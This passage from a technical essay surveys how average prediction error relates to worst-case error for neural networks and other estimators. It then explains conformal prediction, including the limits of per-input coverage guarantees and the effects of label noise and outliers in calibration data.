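
where $v_d$ is the volume of a ball of radius 1 in $d$ dimensions. The table solves this for $L=1$.

| Dimensions | Highest possible peak if the average is 0.0001 | Average that rules out a peak above 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | $10^{-4}$ |
| 2 | 0.05 | $10^{-6}$ |
| 3 | 0.10 | $10^{-8}$ |
| 5 | 0.22 | $9\times10^{-13}$ |
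| 10 | 0.49 | $2\times10^{-23}$ |

Peaks can be even higher at the boundary. At a corner of the cube, only $1/2^d$ of the cone lies inside, so in ten dimensions the peak can reach 0.93. If the data distribution gives some region no weight, the average error does not limit errors deep inside that region.

The conversion is much better when the error function has many bounded derivatives, because a tall, narrow peak then needs large higher derivatives as well as a steep slope. In Ding, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality in Uniform Convergence of Deep Neural Networks*, the tool for this is the Gagliardo–Nirenberg inequality. If $A$ bounds the error function and its derivatives up to order $s$, then, up to a constant,

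$$\max e\ \lesssim\ A^{\frac{d}{2s+d}}\,(\text{root-mean-square error})^{\frac{2s}{2s+d}} .$$

With $A=1$, ten dimensions and a root-mean-square error of 0.0001, the right-hand side is 0.22 for $s=1$ and 0.002 for $s=10$.

### Smooth targets and noisy labels

The conversion allows for the worst error function with a given average. A good fitting method need not produce one. Stone (1982), in *Optimal Global Rates of Convergence for Nonparametric Regression*, determined the best possible rates for a target with $s$ derivatives and noisy labels. They are called minimax rates, because they describe the method whose error on the least favourable target is smallest:

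$$\text{average error: } n^{-\frac{s}{2s+d}},\qquad \text{maximum error: } \Big(\frac{\log n}{n}\Big)^{\frac{s}{2s+d}} .$$

The first rate holds for the mean absolute error, the root-mean-square error and every other finite power.

To see roughly where the logarithm comes from, we can divide the cube into cells of width $b$ and fit a simple polynomial to the labels in each. The best such polynomial differs from the target by about $b^s$. Each cell contains about $nb^d$ samples, so noise adds an error of about $1/\sqrt{nb^d}$. Choosing $b$ to make these two errors equal gives the first rate. The maximum error depends on the largest noise error over all cells, and the largest of $N$ independent Gaussian errors is about $\sqrt{2\log N}$ times the typical one. The number of cells is a power of $n$, so the noise term grows by a factor of about $\sqrt{\log n}$. Making the two errors equal again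 gives the second rate.

For a function of one input with two derivatives, the formulas give an average error of 0.025 and a maximum error of 0.061 at 10,000 samples, ignoring constants. Reducing the maximum error to 0.025 takes about 117,000 samples, twelve times as many. Higher dimensions increase the data needed to halve either error by the same factor. Halving takes about $2^{2+d/s}$ times as much data, which for $s=2$ is a factor of 6 in one dimension and 128 in ten.

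The conversion alone gives a much slower rate for the maximum error. For a Lipschitz target in ten dimensions, the average error shrinks as $n^{-1/12}$. Substituting this into the inequality above gives a bound of order $n^{-1/72}$ on the maximum error, whereas Stone's rate is $(\log n/n)^{1/12}$.

### Methods that reach the rate and methods that miss it

*Optimal Uniform Convergence Rates and Asymptotic Normality for Series Estimators* (2014) shows that least-squares fits with splines or wavelets attain Stone's rate for the maximum error. These models are weighted sums of fixed functions. Ding and colleagues use ordinary linear regression to explain why this form helps. The maximum error of a fitted linear function is at most a fixed multiple of its root-mean-square error, so when the root-mean-square error is small, the error can't be large at any input.

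ReLU networks are not sums of fixed functions, and Ding and colleagues prove that when they are fitted by least squares, their maximum error can shrink much more slowly than the optimal rate. The setting is favourable, with evenly spread inputs, bounded noise and a smooth target. All the fitted networks must also share one limit on their Lipschitz constants, which rules out fitting the noise with ever steeper spikes. Even so, for the least favourable target and noise, the expected maximum error shrinks no faster than $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, however many derivatives the target has. With ten input variables and ten derivatives, a suitably sized network has a root-mean-square error of order $n^{-1/3}$, ignoring logarithms, which is optimal. Halving that error takes 8 times as much data, while halving the maximum error can take about 2,000 times as much.

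They attribute this to the kinks in ReLU networks, which prevent the conversion from using more than one derivative. Networks with smooth activation functions, such as SiLU and GELU, which are common in language models, have no kinks, and Ding and colleagues prove a maximum-error rate for them that is nearly as good as their average-error rate. The maximum-error rate can also avoid the dependence on $d$ if the target is built up from functions of a few variables each. A version with Huber's loss covers heavy-tailed noise.

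A weak point in the argument is the theorem's assumption that the candidate networks' derivatives of every order stay within set limits over the whole cube. Ding and colleagues show that networks which approximate the target well can meet such limits outside a small part of the cube, but they have no proof for that part, which a guarantee at every input must also cover.

Adversarial training is another remedy. *Sup-Norm Convergence of Deep Neural Network Estimator for Nonparametric Regression* (2023) proves that a form of it attains the minimax rate for the maximum error. Ding and colleagues point out that this approach relies on a preliminary estimate whose maximum error goes to zero.

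### Targets that are themselves networks

Stone assumes that the target is smooth everywhere. If we know only that a neural network can represent or closely approximate the target, the problem is hard even without noise, so the results below all assume exact labels.

Grohs and Voigtlaender (2021), in *Proof of the Theory-to-Practice Gap in Deep Learning via Sampling Complexity bounds*, consider targets that a ReLU network with $k$ weights can approximate to within $k^{-\alpha}$ at every input. If $\alpha=4$, ten weights achieve an error of 0.0001. One might hope that finding those ten weights takes about ten samples. Polynomials do behave this way, but for networks with at most $\ell\ge3$ layers and weights of bounded size, the best rate any method can guarantee for the maximum error is

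$$n^{-\beta},\qquad \beta=\frac1d\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\alpha+\lfloor \ell/2\rfloor}.$$

So $\beta$ never exceeds $1/d$, however large $\alpha$ is. With $\alpha=4$, four layers and ten inputs, $\beta$ is 1/15, and halving the error takes about 33,000 times as many samples. If the number of layers is unlimited, no rate $n^{-\beta}$ with $\beta>0$ can be guaranteed. The root-mean-square error can fall much faster, at rates close to $n^{-1/2}$ in any dimension when $\alpha$ is large.

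Rates describe what happens as $n$ grows and do not by themselves give a sample size. Berner and colleagues supply one. For networks with $L$ layers of width up to $3d$ and weights between $-c$ and $c$, they prove that a maximum error of $\varepsilon=1/1024$ requires at least

$$2^d\,c^{dL}\,(3d)^{d(L-2)}$$

samples, and that for other accuracies the number grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. With three layers and $c=1$ this is $(6d)^d$, or 5,832 samples for three inputs and $6\times10^{17}$ for ten. The ten-input network has only 1,291 parameters. For 15 inputs, seven layers and $c=2$ the bound is about $10^{160}$.

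### The hidden spike

Berner and colleagues prove their bound by placing a spike between the samples. For each coordinate, a ReLU network can compute a tent function that peaks at 1 at a chosen value and is zero or negative when the coordinate is more than $w$ from that value. Adding the $d$ tent functions, subtracting $d-1$ and setting negative values to zero leaves a single spike, because the sum can exceed $d-1$ only where all the tent functions are positive. Bounded weights limit the network's slope, so the tallest possible spike of width $w$ has a height of order $w$.

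There is always room for such a spike. *Theory-to-Practice Gap for Neural Networks and Neural Operators* (Grohs, Lanthaler and Trautner, 2025) gives the shortest argument. If each of the $n$ samples is surrounded by a cube that extends a distance $r$ in every coordinate direction, the cubes together fill at most $n(2r)^d$ of the input region, so at least half of it is uncovered when $r=\tfrac12(2n)^{-1/d}$. For a million samples, $r$ is 0.00000025 in one dimension and 0.12 in ten.

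A spike of height $h$ in an uncovered place can point up or down without changing any label, like the bump between data points described earlier. Every method is therefore wrong by at least $h$ in one of the two cases. Since $h$ is of order $w$, and $w$ can be of order $n^{-1/d}$, guaranteeing an error of at most $\varepsilon$ requires on the order of $\varepsilon^{-d}$ samples.

Choosing samples adaptively does not help. Until a sample lands on the spike, every label is zero, so an adaptive method picks the same inputs as for a function that is zero everywhere. We can work out those inputs in advance and place the spike elsewhere. Random choices do not help either. Berner and colleagues lay out a grid of non-overlapping spikes, at least twice as many as there are samples, so every set of samples misses at least half of them.

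Average error is easier to guarantee because the same spike fills only about $1/n$ of the cube and so adds little to the average. A guarantee that covers only most inputs can exclude the spike altogether. Grohs and colleagues show that when the error is raised to the power $q$, averaged, and the $q$-th root taken, the guaranteed rate is at best $n^{-(1/q+1/d)}$. In ten dimensions that is $n^{-1.1}$ for the mean absolute error, $n^{-0.6}$ for the root-mean-square error and $n^{-0.1}$ for the maximum. Whether these limits can be reached is an open problem.

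For the maximum error, Berner and colleagues also prove an upper bound that grows as $\varepsilon^{-d}$. Their method gives each input the label of a nearby sample, and the network's Lipschitz constant limits the error, much as in the trusted-domain bound for robots. The upper and lower bounds match only in how they depend on $\varepsilon$. For the three-layer network with ten inputs, the upper bound is about $10^{70}$ samples and the lower bound is $6\times10^{17}$. Berner and colleagues suspect that neither bound is the best possible.

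Strict limits on the weights weaken the lower bound considerably. If the absolute values of the weights in each layer of that network add up to at most 1, the bound exceeds a single sample only for $\varepsilon$ below about $4\times10^{-6}$, so it is uninformative at ordinary accuracies.

Grohs and Voigtlaender conclude that their results "disqualify" deep learning where high accuracy at every input is required and nothing else is known about the target. The second condition is essential because the theorems show that every method fails on some target network. Berner and colleagues leave open whether methods fail on typical ones.

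### Spikes in trained networks

Their experiments suggest that the problem also occurs with targets that were not specially built. They generated 40 "teacher" networks with random weights for one-dimensional inputs and another 40 for three-dimensional inputs, then trained "student" networks on between 100 and 100,000 exact labels from each teacher. Varying the width, batch size and random seed gave 8,640 training runs in all. For each sample size, they kept the training settings with the smallest error on the hardest teacher.

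The maximum error stayed well above the average errors throughout. With one input, it seemed to stop falling as samples were added. In one case with 100 samples, the student had a mean error of 0.00024 and a maximum error of 0.0027, eleven times as large, because the teacher had narrow spikes that no sample landed on.

The gap is larger in the earlier fit to a wavy function, where 1,000 samples gave an average error of 0.0028 and a maximum of 0.19. The target was $\log(\sin(50x)+2)+\sin(5x)$, whose slope never exceeds about 34. By the cone argument, an error with that average and peak must have a slope of at least 13 somewhere, or at least 6 if the peak is at the end of the interval. A student that briefly fails to follow the target could easily produce such a slope.

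These experiments cover at most three inputs, where the lower bound is still modest. Random teachers may be easier or harder to learn than real targets. The experiments also measure the maximum over a finite set of random test inputs, which can miss the highest point of a spike.

### Prior knowledge that rules out spikes

Networks are hard to learn at every input because a small network can be zero almost everywhere and still have a spike. Polynomials avoid this problem because exact labels at $n$ distinct points determine a one-variable polynomial of degree below $n$, leaving no error at any input. Berner and colleagues note that similar results hold for polynomials in many variables with few non-zero terms, using methods from compressed sensing, and for suitable kernel spaces. If a polynomial is known to approximate the target well, one can fit the polynomial first and then rewrite it as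 a network. This differs greatly from normal network training, since most of the weights would be fixed in advance.

Even for polynomials, accuracy at every input can require many samples when the data are noisy. *Tight $L_\infty$ Sample Complexity for Low-Degree and Sparse Boolean Polynomials* (van Doornmalen, Molina and colleagues, 2026) studies functions of $d$ switches, each set to $+1$ or $-1$. The intended use is to fit a polynomial to costly simulations and then search for the setting with the highest predicted value. If the fit is within $\varepsilon$ everywhere, the true value at the chosen setting is within $2\varepsilon$ of the maximum. A small average error doesn't guarantee this. For example, suppose $f$ is the average of 10,000 switches, which is typically about 0.01 in size. The model $-4f$ has a root-mean-square error of only 0.05, but maximising it selects the setting where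 $f$ is $-1$, its lowest value.

The table gives the order of the number of samples needed for a small maximum error. The noisy column omits a factor of $\sigma^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise, and the figure for sparse polynomials with exact data omits logarithmic factors.

| Polynomial in $d$ switches | Exact labels | Noisy labels |
|---|---|---|
| Degree at most $k$ ($k$ fixed) | $d^k$ | $d^{k+1}$ |
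| At most $t$ terms ($t\le d$) | $dt$ | $dt^2$ |

For a small average error with exact labels and fixed degree, a number of samples proportional to $\log d$ is enough.

The extra factor of $d$ for low-degree polynomials arises for the same reason as Stone's logarithm. With $d$ switches there are $2^d$ settings, and the largest of $2^d$ Gaussian errors is up to about $\sqrt{2d\log2}$ times the typical one. For 100 switches, the largest error is up to about 12 times the typical one, so reducing it to the typical size takes up to about 140 times as many samples. Van Doornmalen and colleagues prove that no method can avoid a factor of order $d$, even if it chooses its samples adaptively.

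Nobody has yet settled which assumption is right for images and other data with thousands of inputs. Binev, Bonito and colleagues observe in *Optimal Learning* (2023) that the classical smoothness classes all need exponentially many samples in high dimensions. They describe finding classes that suit an application and avoid this requirement as a general open question.

### When noise limits accuracy and when sparsity does

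Separate theories cover noisy and exact labels. With exact labels, the natural benchmark is optimal recovery. Binev and colleagues describe it in terms of the smallest ball containing all the functions that satisfy the assumptions and agree with the data, with distance measured by the chosen error. The centre of the ball is the best prediction, and its radius is the smallest error that anyone can guarantee. For Lipschitz functions and the maximum error, the centre is the prediction halfway between the upper and lower limits.

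For a target with $s$ derivatives in $d$ dimensions and $n$ well-placed samples, the optimal-recovery error is of order $n^{-s/d}$. With noisy labels, the classical rate is the slower $n^{-s/(2s+d)}$. The noiseless rate should return as the noise shrinks to zero, but the proof of the noisy rate doesn't show this, because it fixes the noise level and its constants depend on that level in an unknown way.

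DeVore, Nowak and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Recovery Meets Minimax Estimation*, join the two theories. For Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ and a target whose smoothness is bounded at every input, the best possible average error is of order

$$n^{-s/d}+\min\Big\{1,\Big(\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\Big)^{\frac{s}{2s+d}}\Big\},$$

with constants that depend on neither $\sigma$ nor $n$. The first term is the error that remains with perfect labels, so it measures sparsity. The second measures noise. They are equal when

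$$\sigma=n^{-s/d}.$$

Noise therefore limits accuracy once its standard deviation exceeds the error that would remain with noiseless labels. The table uses $s=2$, $\sigma=0.1$ and 10,000 samples, with all constants set to 1.

| Inputs | Sparsity term | Noise term | Samples at which noise takes over |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00000001 | 0.004 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 10 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 100 |
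| 10 | 0.16 | 0.14 | 100,000 |
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.32 | $10^{10}$ |

With one or two inputs, noise almost always limits accuracy, and halving $\sigma$ then helps as much as quadrupling the number of samples. With 20 inputs, sparsity limits accuracy at any realistic sample size, so more careful labelling would help little.

For the maximum error, DeVore and colleagues state the corresponding result without a detailed proof. Under the same smoothness assumption, the sparsity term stays the same and the noise term becomes

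$$\Big(\frac{\sigma^2\log(n/\sigma^2)}{n}\Big)^{\frac{s}{2s+d}} .$$

For fixed $\sigma$ this is Stone's rate, and as $\sigma$ goes to zero it vanishes and leaves the optimal-recovery rate.

The small difference between average and maximum error depends on a smoothness bound that holds at every input. If the bound applies only to the mean square of the derivatives, the target's roughness can all lie in one narrow spike. With two input variables and a bound of this kind on derivatives up to second order, the average error from exact labels shrinks as $1/n$ but the maximum only as $1/\sqrt n$, so 10,000 samples give errors of roughly 0.0001 and 0.01. With noisy labels, the average error shrinks as $n^{-1/3}$ and the maximum, up to a logarithmic factor, as $n^{-1/4}$.

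These rates also assume that the samples are placed well, for instance on a regular grid. Otherwise, noise can limit accuracy in some parts of the input region and sparsity in others. Close to the chemist's runs, the errors in her timings matter more than sparsity, but sparsity matters more in the middle of her gap between 60 and 80 °C, where more precise timing would help little.

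## Can a prediction set be guaranteed for each individual input?

Error bounds for individual inputs usually require assuming a limit on how rough the target is, which data cannot confirm. Conformal prediction does not require this assumption. For any model and data distribution, it outputs a set of labels that contains the true label with a stated probability, such as 90%, averaged over inputs. Without further assumptions, no method can guarantee that probability at each input and still output sets small enough to be useful.

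### How split conformal prediction works

Suppose a courier company has a model that predicts delivery times and wants intervals around the predictions. Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2026), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, describe the simplest method, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration points and a target of 90%, it has four steps:

1. Fit the model to one part of the data and set aside 99 other deliveries for calibration.
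2. Give each of the 99 a score that measures how badly the model did, here the gap between predicted and actual time.
3. Sort the scores and call the 90th smallest $q$.
4. For a new delivery, output every time whose score would be at most $q$, which is the prediction plus or minus $q$.

With $n$ calibration points and a permitted miss rate $\alpha$, the rule selects the score with rank $(1-\alpha)(n+1)$, rounded up. Here $n=99$ and $\alpha=0.1$, so the rank is $0.9\times100=90$.

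The proof requires only exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the data points is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The model was fitted without the 99 deliveries or the new one, so their 100 scores are exchangeable too. Ignoring ties, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It exceeds $q$ only if it is one of the ten largest, which happens with 10% probability. The interval therefore contains the actual time with 90% probability. This probability is called marginal coverage, and ties can only raise it.

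The argument does not depend on the quality of the model, but a bad model has large scores, so $q$ is large and the intervals are wide. With fewer than nine calibration points, the rank the rule requires is larger than the number of scores, so the interval has to be infinite.

In classification, a common score is 1 minus the model's predicted probability for a label, so the set contains every label with a high enough probability. The predicted probabilities do not have to be calibrated, that is, match actual frequencies.

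The 90% is also an average over calibration sets. Hulsman (2022), in *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction*, proves that the coverage from a single calibration set follows a Beta distribution or does better. For 99 points and the 90th smallest score, that distribution has a mean of 90% and a standard deviation of 3 percentage points, so about 6% of calibration sets can give coverage below 85%. Taking the 95th smallest score instead ensures at least 90% coverage with 97% confidence.

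### How 90% on average can mean 18% for some

Suppose 90% of the parcels go to cities, where the model's errors are Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 hour. The other 10% go to islands, where the standard deviation is 10 hours. With plenty of calibration data, $q$ is 2.33 hours. The intervals then contain the actual time for 98% of city parcels but only 18% of island parcels, or 90% of parcels overall.

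A different score can change how the misses are distributed across groups. The table shows the interval half-width and coverage for each group.

| Score | Cities | Islands | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in hours | ±2.33 hours, 98% | ±2.33 hours, 18% | 4.7 hours |
| Error divided by its standard deviation | ±1.64 hours, 90% | ±16.4 hours, 90% | 6.3 hours |
| Score that minimises average length | ±2.17 hours, 97% | ±3.4 hours, 27% | 4.6 hours |

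The last row follows from a theorem in *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026). The theorem states that, among all methods with guaranteed marginal coverage, the expected set size is smallest when the score is 1 divided by the probability density of the label given the input. Each hour of interval width covers far more city parcels than island parcels, so this score leaves most island parcels uncovered. Comparing methods by average set size at 90% marginal coverage therefore favours methods that often fail to cover the difficult inputs.

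Dividing by the standard deviation works here because we know it for both groups. In practice we have to estimate it, and where data are sparse the estimate can be badly wrong without affecting the marginal guarantee.

### Why no method can guarantee every input

Conditional coverage requires

$$P\big(Y\in C(x)\mid X=x\big)\ge1-\alpha$$

at every input $x$, where $C(x)$ is the prediction set and the probability is over the training data and the new label. This is a fixed-input guarantee at each input, so it is weaker than an all-points guarantee. It is still too strong. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference*, restate a result that Vovk proved in 2012 and Lei and Wasserman in 2014. If a method has conditional coverage for every possible data distribution, then its intervals have infinite expected length at almost every input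 that has zero probability of occurring exactly. When the inputs have a continuous distribution, that is almost every input there is.

Tibshirani and colleagues prove this by changing the distribution of delivery times at one such input $x_0$, and nowhere else, so that every time between 0 and $T$ hours is equally likely there. The training data almost surely contain no example at $x_0$, so the change doesn't affect them or the sets the method outputs. After the change, 90% coverage at $x_0$ requires the set there to include, on average, at least 90% of the range from 0 to $T$. The set's expected length is therefore at least $0.9\,T$ under the original distribution too. Since $T$ can be as large as we like, that expected length is infinite.

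With a finite number of classes, the same argument shows that the set is finite but still useless. For ten classes and 90% coverage, the set at $x_0$ must contain at least nine labels on average. A method that ignores the data can achieve the same coverage and average size by outputting all ten labels with probability 90% and an empty set otherwise.

Tibshirani and colleagues derive these results from the theory of hypothesis tests. For each trial label, conformal prediction tests whether the calibration data and the new point, with that label attached, are exchangeable. The prediction set contains the labels that the test does not reject. The coverage guarantee limits how often the test rejects the true label. The size of the set depends on how often the test rejects other labels, which is its power. A theorem that Kraft published in 1955 and credited to Le Cam limits the power to at most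 $\alpha$ plus the total variation distance between the two hypotheses, which is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same event. If the hypotheses differ only in the labels at an input nobody has sampled, this distance is zero, so the test rejects a randomly chosen label no more than 10% of the time.

The same theory shows that switching to another kind of method would not help, because any method with marginal coverage for all exchangeable distributions is a form of conformal prediction.

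The impossibility comes from extreme sparsity. When inputs are continuous, none appears twice, so even a billion examples leave $x_0$ unseen. Networks are hard to learn at every input for the same reason, because a spike can hide between samples. Bounded weights limit the height of that spike, but no such limit applies here.

A prediction set can be guaranteed for each individual input when inputs repeat. If a drug comes in five fixed doses, for example, an analyst can calibrate separately at each dose, given at least nine calibration points per dose. Strong assumptions also make the guarantee possible. If the target is linear and the noise is Gaussian with constant variance, the textbook interval for least-squares regression has exact coverage at every input.

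### Coverage on every group above a given size

Barber and colleagues examine a weaker requirement, coverage of at least $1-\alpha$ within every group that makes up at least a share $g$ of inputs. Marginal coverage of $1-\alpha g$ is enough, because even if all the misses fall in one group of share $g$, the miss rate there is at most $\alpha g/g=\alpha$. For 90% coverage on every group of 5% or more, this approach requires marginal coverage of $1-0.1\times0.05$, or 99.5%.

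This looks wasteful, but they prove that no method can do essentially better. Let $L(p)$ be the shortest average length with marginal coverage $p$ that anyone could achieve by knowing the distribution. When the inputs are continuous, every method with the group guarantee has an average length of at least

$$\min_{0\le c\le1}\ \frac{1-\alpha}{1-c\alpha}\,L(1-c\alpha g).$$

Setting $c=1$ gives the length at the raised marginal coverage. Smaller values of $c$ correspond to using even wider intervals but occasionally returning an empty set. For Gaussian errors with the same spread everywhere, this does not reduce the average length at these levels. The intervals must average 5.6 standard deviations in length, compared with 3.3 for ordinary 90% coverage. Raising the coverage also increases the minimum number of calibration points from nine to 199.

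The reason is roughly that, when no input repeats in the data, we cannot tell random labels from labels that are a fixed but very irregular function of the input. In the second case, each input is either covered or missed, so the missed inputs form a group of their own. If they make up 1% of the population, adding covered inputs until the group reaches 5% gives it 80% coverage. To keep coverage at 90% or more in every group of that size, the missed inputs can make up at most 0.5% of the population.

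If the courier uses one interval width for all parcels, 99.5% marginal coverage requires intervals of about ±19.6 hours, or 39 hours long.

### Groups named in advance

Most of the groups in that guarantee are collections of unrelated inputs that nobody would ask about. Prediction sets can be much smaller if the guarantee covers only groups chosen before anyone looks at the calibration data. If the groups do not overlap, the analyst calibrates separately within each, as *Uncertainty Quantification for Quantum Fidelity Estimation* (2026) describes, and the argument about ranks applies in every group. The courier then gets 90% coverage for both cities and islands, with an average interval length of 6.3 hours.

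Small groups have few calibration points, though. Of 99 calibration parcels, only about ten go to islands, so the island interval depends on the largest of ten scores. Its coverage averages 91%, but a given set of ten has a $0.8^{10}$, or 11%, chance of giving coverage below 80%.

Groups can also be defined by the true label. The analyst computes a separate threshold for each class from that class's calibration examples, and includes a label in the set if its score is below the threshold for that class. A spam filter calibrated this way includes the label "spam" in the set for at least 90% of spam messages, even if spam is rare, as long as there are enough calibration examples of it.

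When groups overlap, Barber and colleagues compute a threshold for every group that has enough calibration points, then use the largest threshold among those groups that contain the new input. This guarantees coverage in every such group. The width of the intervals depends on the VC dimension of the collection of groups, which is the largest number of points that the groups can divide in every possible way. The collection of all balls in $d$ dimensions has VC dimension $d+1$.

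If the VC dimension is far below $gn/\log^2 n$, the intervals are close to the best that this type of method could produce if it knew the distribution exactly. For balls in 20 dimensions, the VC dimension is 21. With $g=0.05$, $gn/\log^2 n$ is about 6 for 10,000 calibration points and 262 for a million, ignoring an unknown constant. If the groups can divide almost every set of $2n+2$ points in every possible way, a slightly stronger version of the guarantee, for all exchangeable data, provably requires intervals as wide as those needed to cover every group. For balls in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image, this applies to any sample of up to 1,535 images. The method may also be too slow to run, because it has to search through all the groups.

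### Reweighted and local coverage

Groups have sharp edges, and a person just outside one gets no protection from it. Gibbs, Cherian and Candès instead require coverage to be right on average under each of a chosen class of weightings $h$ of the inputs:

$$E\Big[h(X)\big(\mathbf 1\{Y\in C(X)\}-(1-\alpha)\big)\Big]=0 .$$

The indicator $\mathbf 1$ is 1 if the set contains the label and 0 otherwise. *PAC-style Bounds on the Conditional Validity of Conformal Predictors* (2026) describes this condition as a way to partly avoid the impossibility results. A weighting that is 1 in a group and 0 elsewhere gives coverage for that group, and one that increases with age gives coverage for a population older than the one in the data.

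The class of weightings has to be limited, because allowing every measurable weighting is equivalent to full conditional coverage, as *Shape-Adaptive Conditional Calibration for Conformal Prediction via Minimax Optimization* (2026) notes. But with a small class, coverage can still vary substantially between inputs. Suppose inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and coverage is 85% in the middle half and 95% in the two outer quarters. The condition for a 90% target then holds for every linear weighting $h(x)=a+bx$, although half of all inputs have only 85% coverage.

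If similar inputs have similar scores, we can also calibrate on the neighbours of the new input. Suppose the probability that a score is below any given value changes by at most $\lambda$ per unit of distance between inputs. If the 99 nearest calibration points all lie within distance $r$ of the new input, using the 90th smallest of their scores as the cutoff gives coverage of at least $0.9-\lambda r$ at that input. *Approximating an Ideal Experiment with Induced Order Statistics* (2026) proves a bound for nearest-neighbour sets at a single chosen input, under local regularity conditions.

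For $\lambda=1$ and $r=0.05$, the guaranteed coverage is 85%. If distance is the largest difference in any coordinate, having about 99 neighbours within 0.05 takes roughly 10,000 evenly spread points in the unit square and 100 million in the six-dimensional unit cube.

*A Unified Theory of Conditional Coverage in Conformal Prediction with Applications* (2026) divides practical methods into those that calibrate locally and those that change the score, for instance by using fitted quantiles. Both are meant to approach conditional coverage as data accumulate while keeping marginal coverage at every sample size. This is a sensible compromise because if the smoothness assumption is wrong, only the local part of the guarantee fails. But $\lambda$, like a Lipschitz constant, has to be assumed.

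### Wrong labels in the calibration set

The argument about ranks treats calibration labels and new labels alike, so it guarantees coverage of the label that someone would record, mistakes included. Users usually want the true label. Sesia, Wang and Tong (2023), in *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels*, calculate the difference. Let $F_k(t)$ be the share of examples truly in class $k$ whose score for that class is at most $t$, and let $\tilde F_k(t)$ be the same share among examples recorded as class $k$. If the calibrated threshold for the class is $q_k$, the true coverage in class $k$ is

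$$1-\alpha+E\big[F_k(q_k)-\tilde F_k(q_k)\big],$$

to within 1 divided by the number of calibration examples recorded in the class plus one. The difference can be positive or negative. According to *Set-Valued Policy Learning* (2026), the corresponding difference for marginal coverage only has to be non-negative at the threshold itself for the guarantee to carry over to true labels.

Random errors usually make the sets too large. Suppose each label has a probability $\eta$ of being replaced by one drawn uniformly from $K$ classes. Then

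$$\text{recorded coverage}=(1-\eta)\times\text{true coverage}+\eta\times\frac{\text{average set size}}{K}.$$

With ten classes, $\eta=0.05$ and an average of one label per set, 90% recorded coverage means 94% true coverage. At higher noise rates, the sets must be larger to include enough of the random labels. With four classes and $\eta=0.2$, even a perfect classifier must include an average of two labels per set to reach 90% recorded coverage.

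Einbinder, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction is Robust to Label Noise*, measured the effect of noisy calibration labels using CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 images that about 50 people each labelled. They took the majority vote as the truth and calibrated a ResNet18 for 90% coverage on 2,000 images with a single annotator's labels, about 5% of which were wrong. Over 30 repetitions, coverage of the true labels on the other 8,000 images averaged about 93%. Calibration on clean labels gave 90% coverage and smaller sets.

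Noise that spreads out numerical labels has a similar effect. If true delivery times vary around the prediction with a standard deviation of 1 hour and a faulty clock adds independent Gaussian noise of the same size, the calibrated interval is ±2.33 hours. This covers 98% of true times but is 41% wider than necessary. *Efficient Conformal Prediction for Regression Models under Label Noise* (2025) also reports that ignoring such noise leads to very large intervals.

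Sets become too small when the errors make labels look more predictable than they are. Suppose 10% of scans show a tumour and half of those are recorded as healthy. A set containing only "healthy" then covers 95% of recorded labels but only 90% of true labels, and it misses every tumour. In simulations with ten classes, Einbinder and colleagues found that moving 5% of labels from rare classes to the most frequent one lowered coverage, while uniform flips at the same rate raised it to about 94%.

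Errors that pull numerical labels towards the average also reduce coverage. If each recorded deviation from the prediction were three quarters of the true one, a nominal 90% interval would cover 78% of true values. In simulations, labels that were always too high reduced coverage too, but not when the model itself had been trained on clean labels.

Einbinder and colleagues argue that users can safely ignore label noise unless it is adversarial or otherwise unusual. That seems too optimistic, since they also note that mislabeling rare classes as common ones is not uncommon in medicine, where a miss matters most for patients in the rare classes. Their guarantee is also only marginal, so coverage may average 93% overall but be much lower in a region where the wrong labels cluster.

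### What the corrections assume

If at most 5% of recorded labels are wrong, a prediction set can contain the recorded label but miss the true one at most 5% of the time. Sets that contain the recorded label at least 95% of the time therefore contain the true label at least 90% of the time, whatever form the errors take. Einbinder and colleagues give a similar correction based on total variation distance, although their formula mistakenly adds the allowance for noise to the permitted miss rate instead of subtracting it. They doubt that the correction is useful in practice. At a noise rate of 10%, guaranteeing 90% coverage would require sets that always contain the recorded label.

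Better corrections require knowing how the errors arise. *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems* (2026) assumes uniform noise at a known rate $\eta$, solves the formula above for true coverage, and searches for the threshold that brings it to 90%. In the ten-class example, this requires recorded coverage of only 86%. The guaranteed coverage falls short of 90% by an amount that depends on the size of the calibration set. *Exploring the Noise Robustness of Online Conformal Prediction* (2025) corrects thresholds that are updated as data arrive, and also requires uniform noise at a known rate.

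Sesia and colleagues allow the label error rate to depend on the true class. They use a known table of these rates to estimate the difference $F_k-\tilde F_k$ and adjust each threshold to cancel it. They prove that coverage is at least $1-\alpha$ in every class, no matter how poor the classifier is. Without the correction, over-coverage is certain only if the score for a class tends to be lowest for examples that truly belong to it, and users can't easily check this with noisy labels.

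The correction includes an allowance for estimation error, which is large for small samples. With four equally common classes and 20% of labels replaced at random, the allowance is about 4.5 percentage points for 1,000 calibration examples per class and 1.5 for 10,000. In simulations of this kind, the corrected sets shrank as calibration data increased, while the uncorrected sets stayed about the same size. A variant that uses the lower of the corrected and uncorrected thresholds gave even smaller sets, but its guarantee needs a stronger assumption.

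Sesia and colleagues also prove a guarantee for when only a confidence region for the table of error rates is available, and they show how to estimate that region from a small set of clean labels. But all their corrections assume that label errors do not depend on the input once the true class is given. Instance-dependent noise violates this assumption.

### Outliers in the calibration set

Because the threshold is a quantile, a few outliers with enormous scores have only a limited effect. Suppose $m$ of the 99 calibration points are such outliers and new inputs are all genuine. If $m$ is at most nine, the 90th smallest score still comes from a genuine point, and the coverage is $90/(100-m)$. Five outliers raise it to about 95%, and nine raise it to about 99%. With ten, the threshold is itself an outlier's score, and the interval can become arbitrarily wide.

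Outliers with scores that are too low reduce coverage, but the effect is smaller. If five calibration deliveries were accidentally used to fit the model and have scores of zero, the threshold is the 85th smallest of the other 94 scores, and coverage falls to 89.5%.

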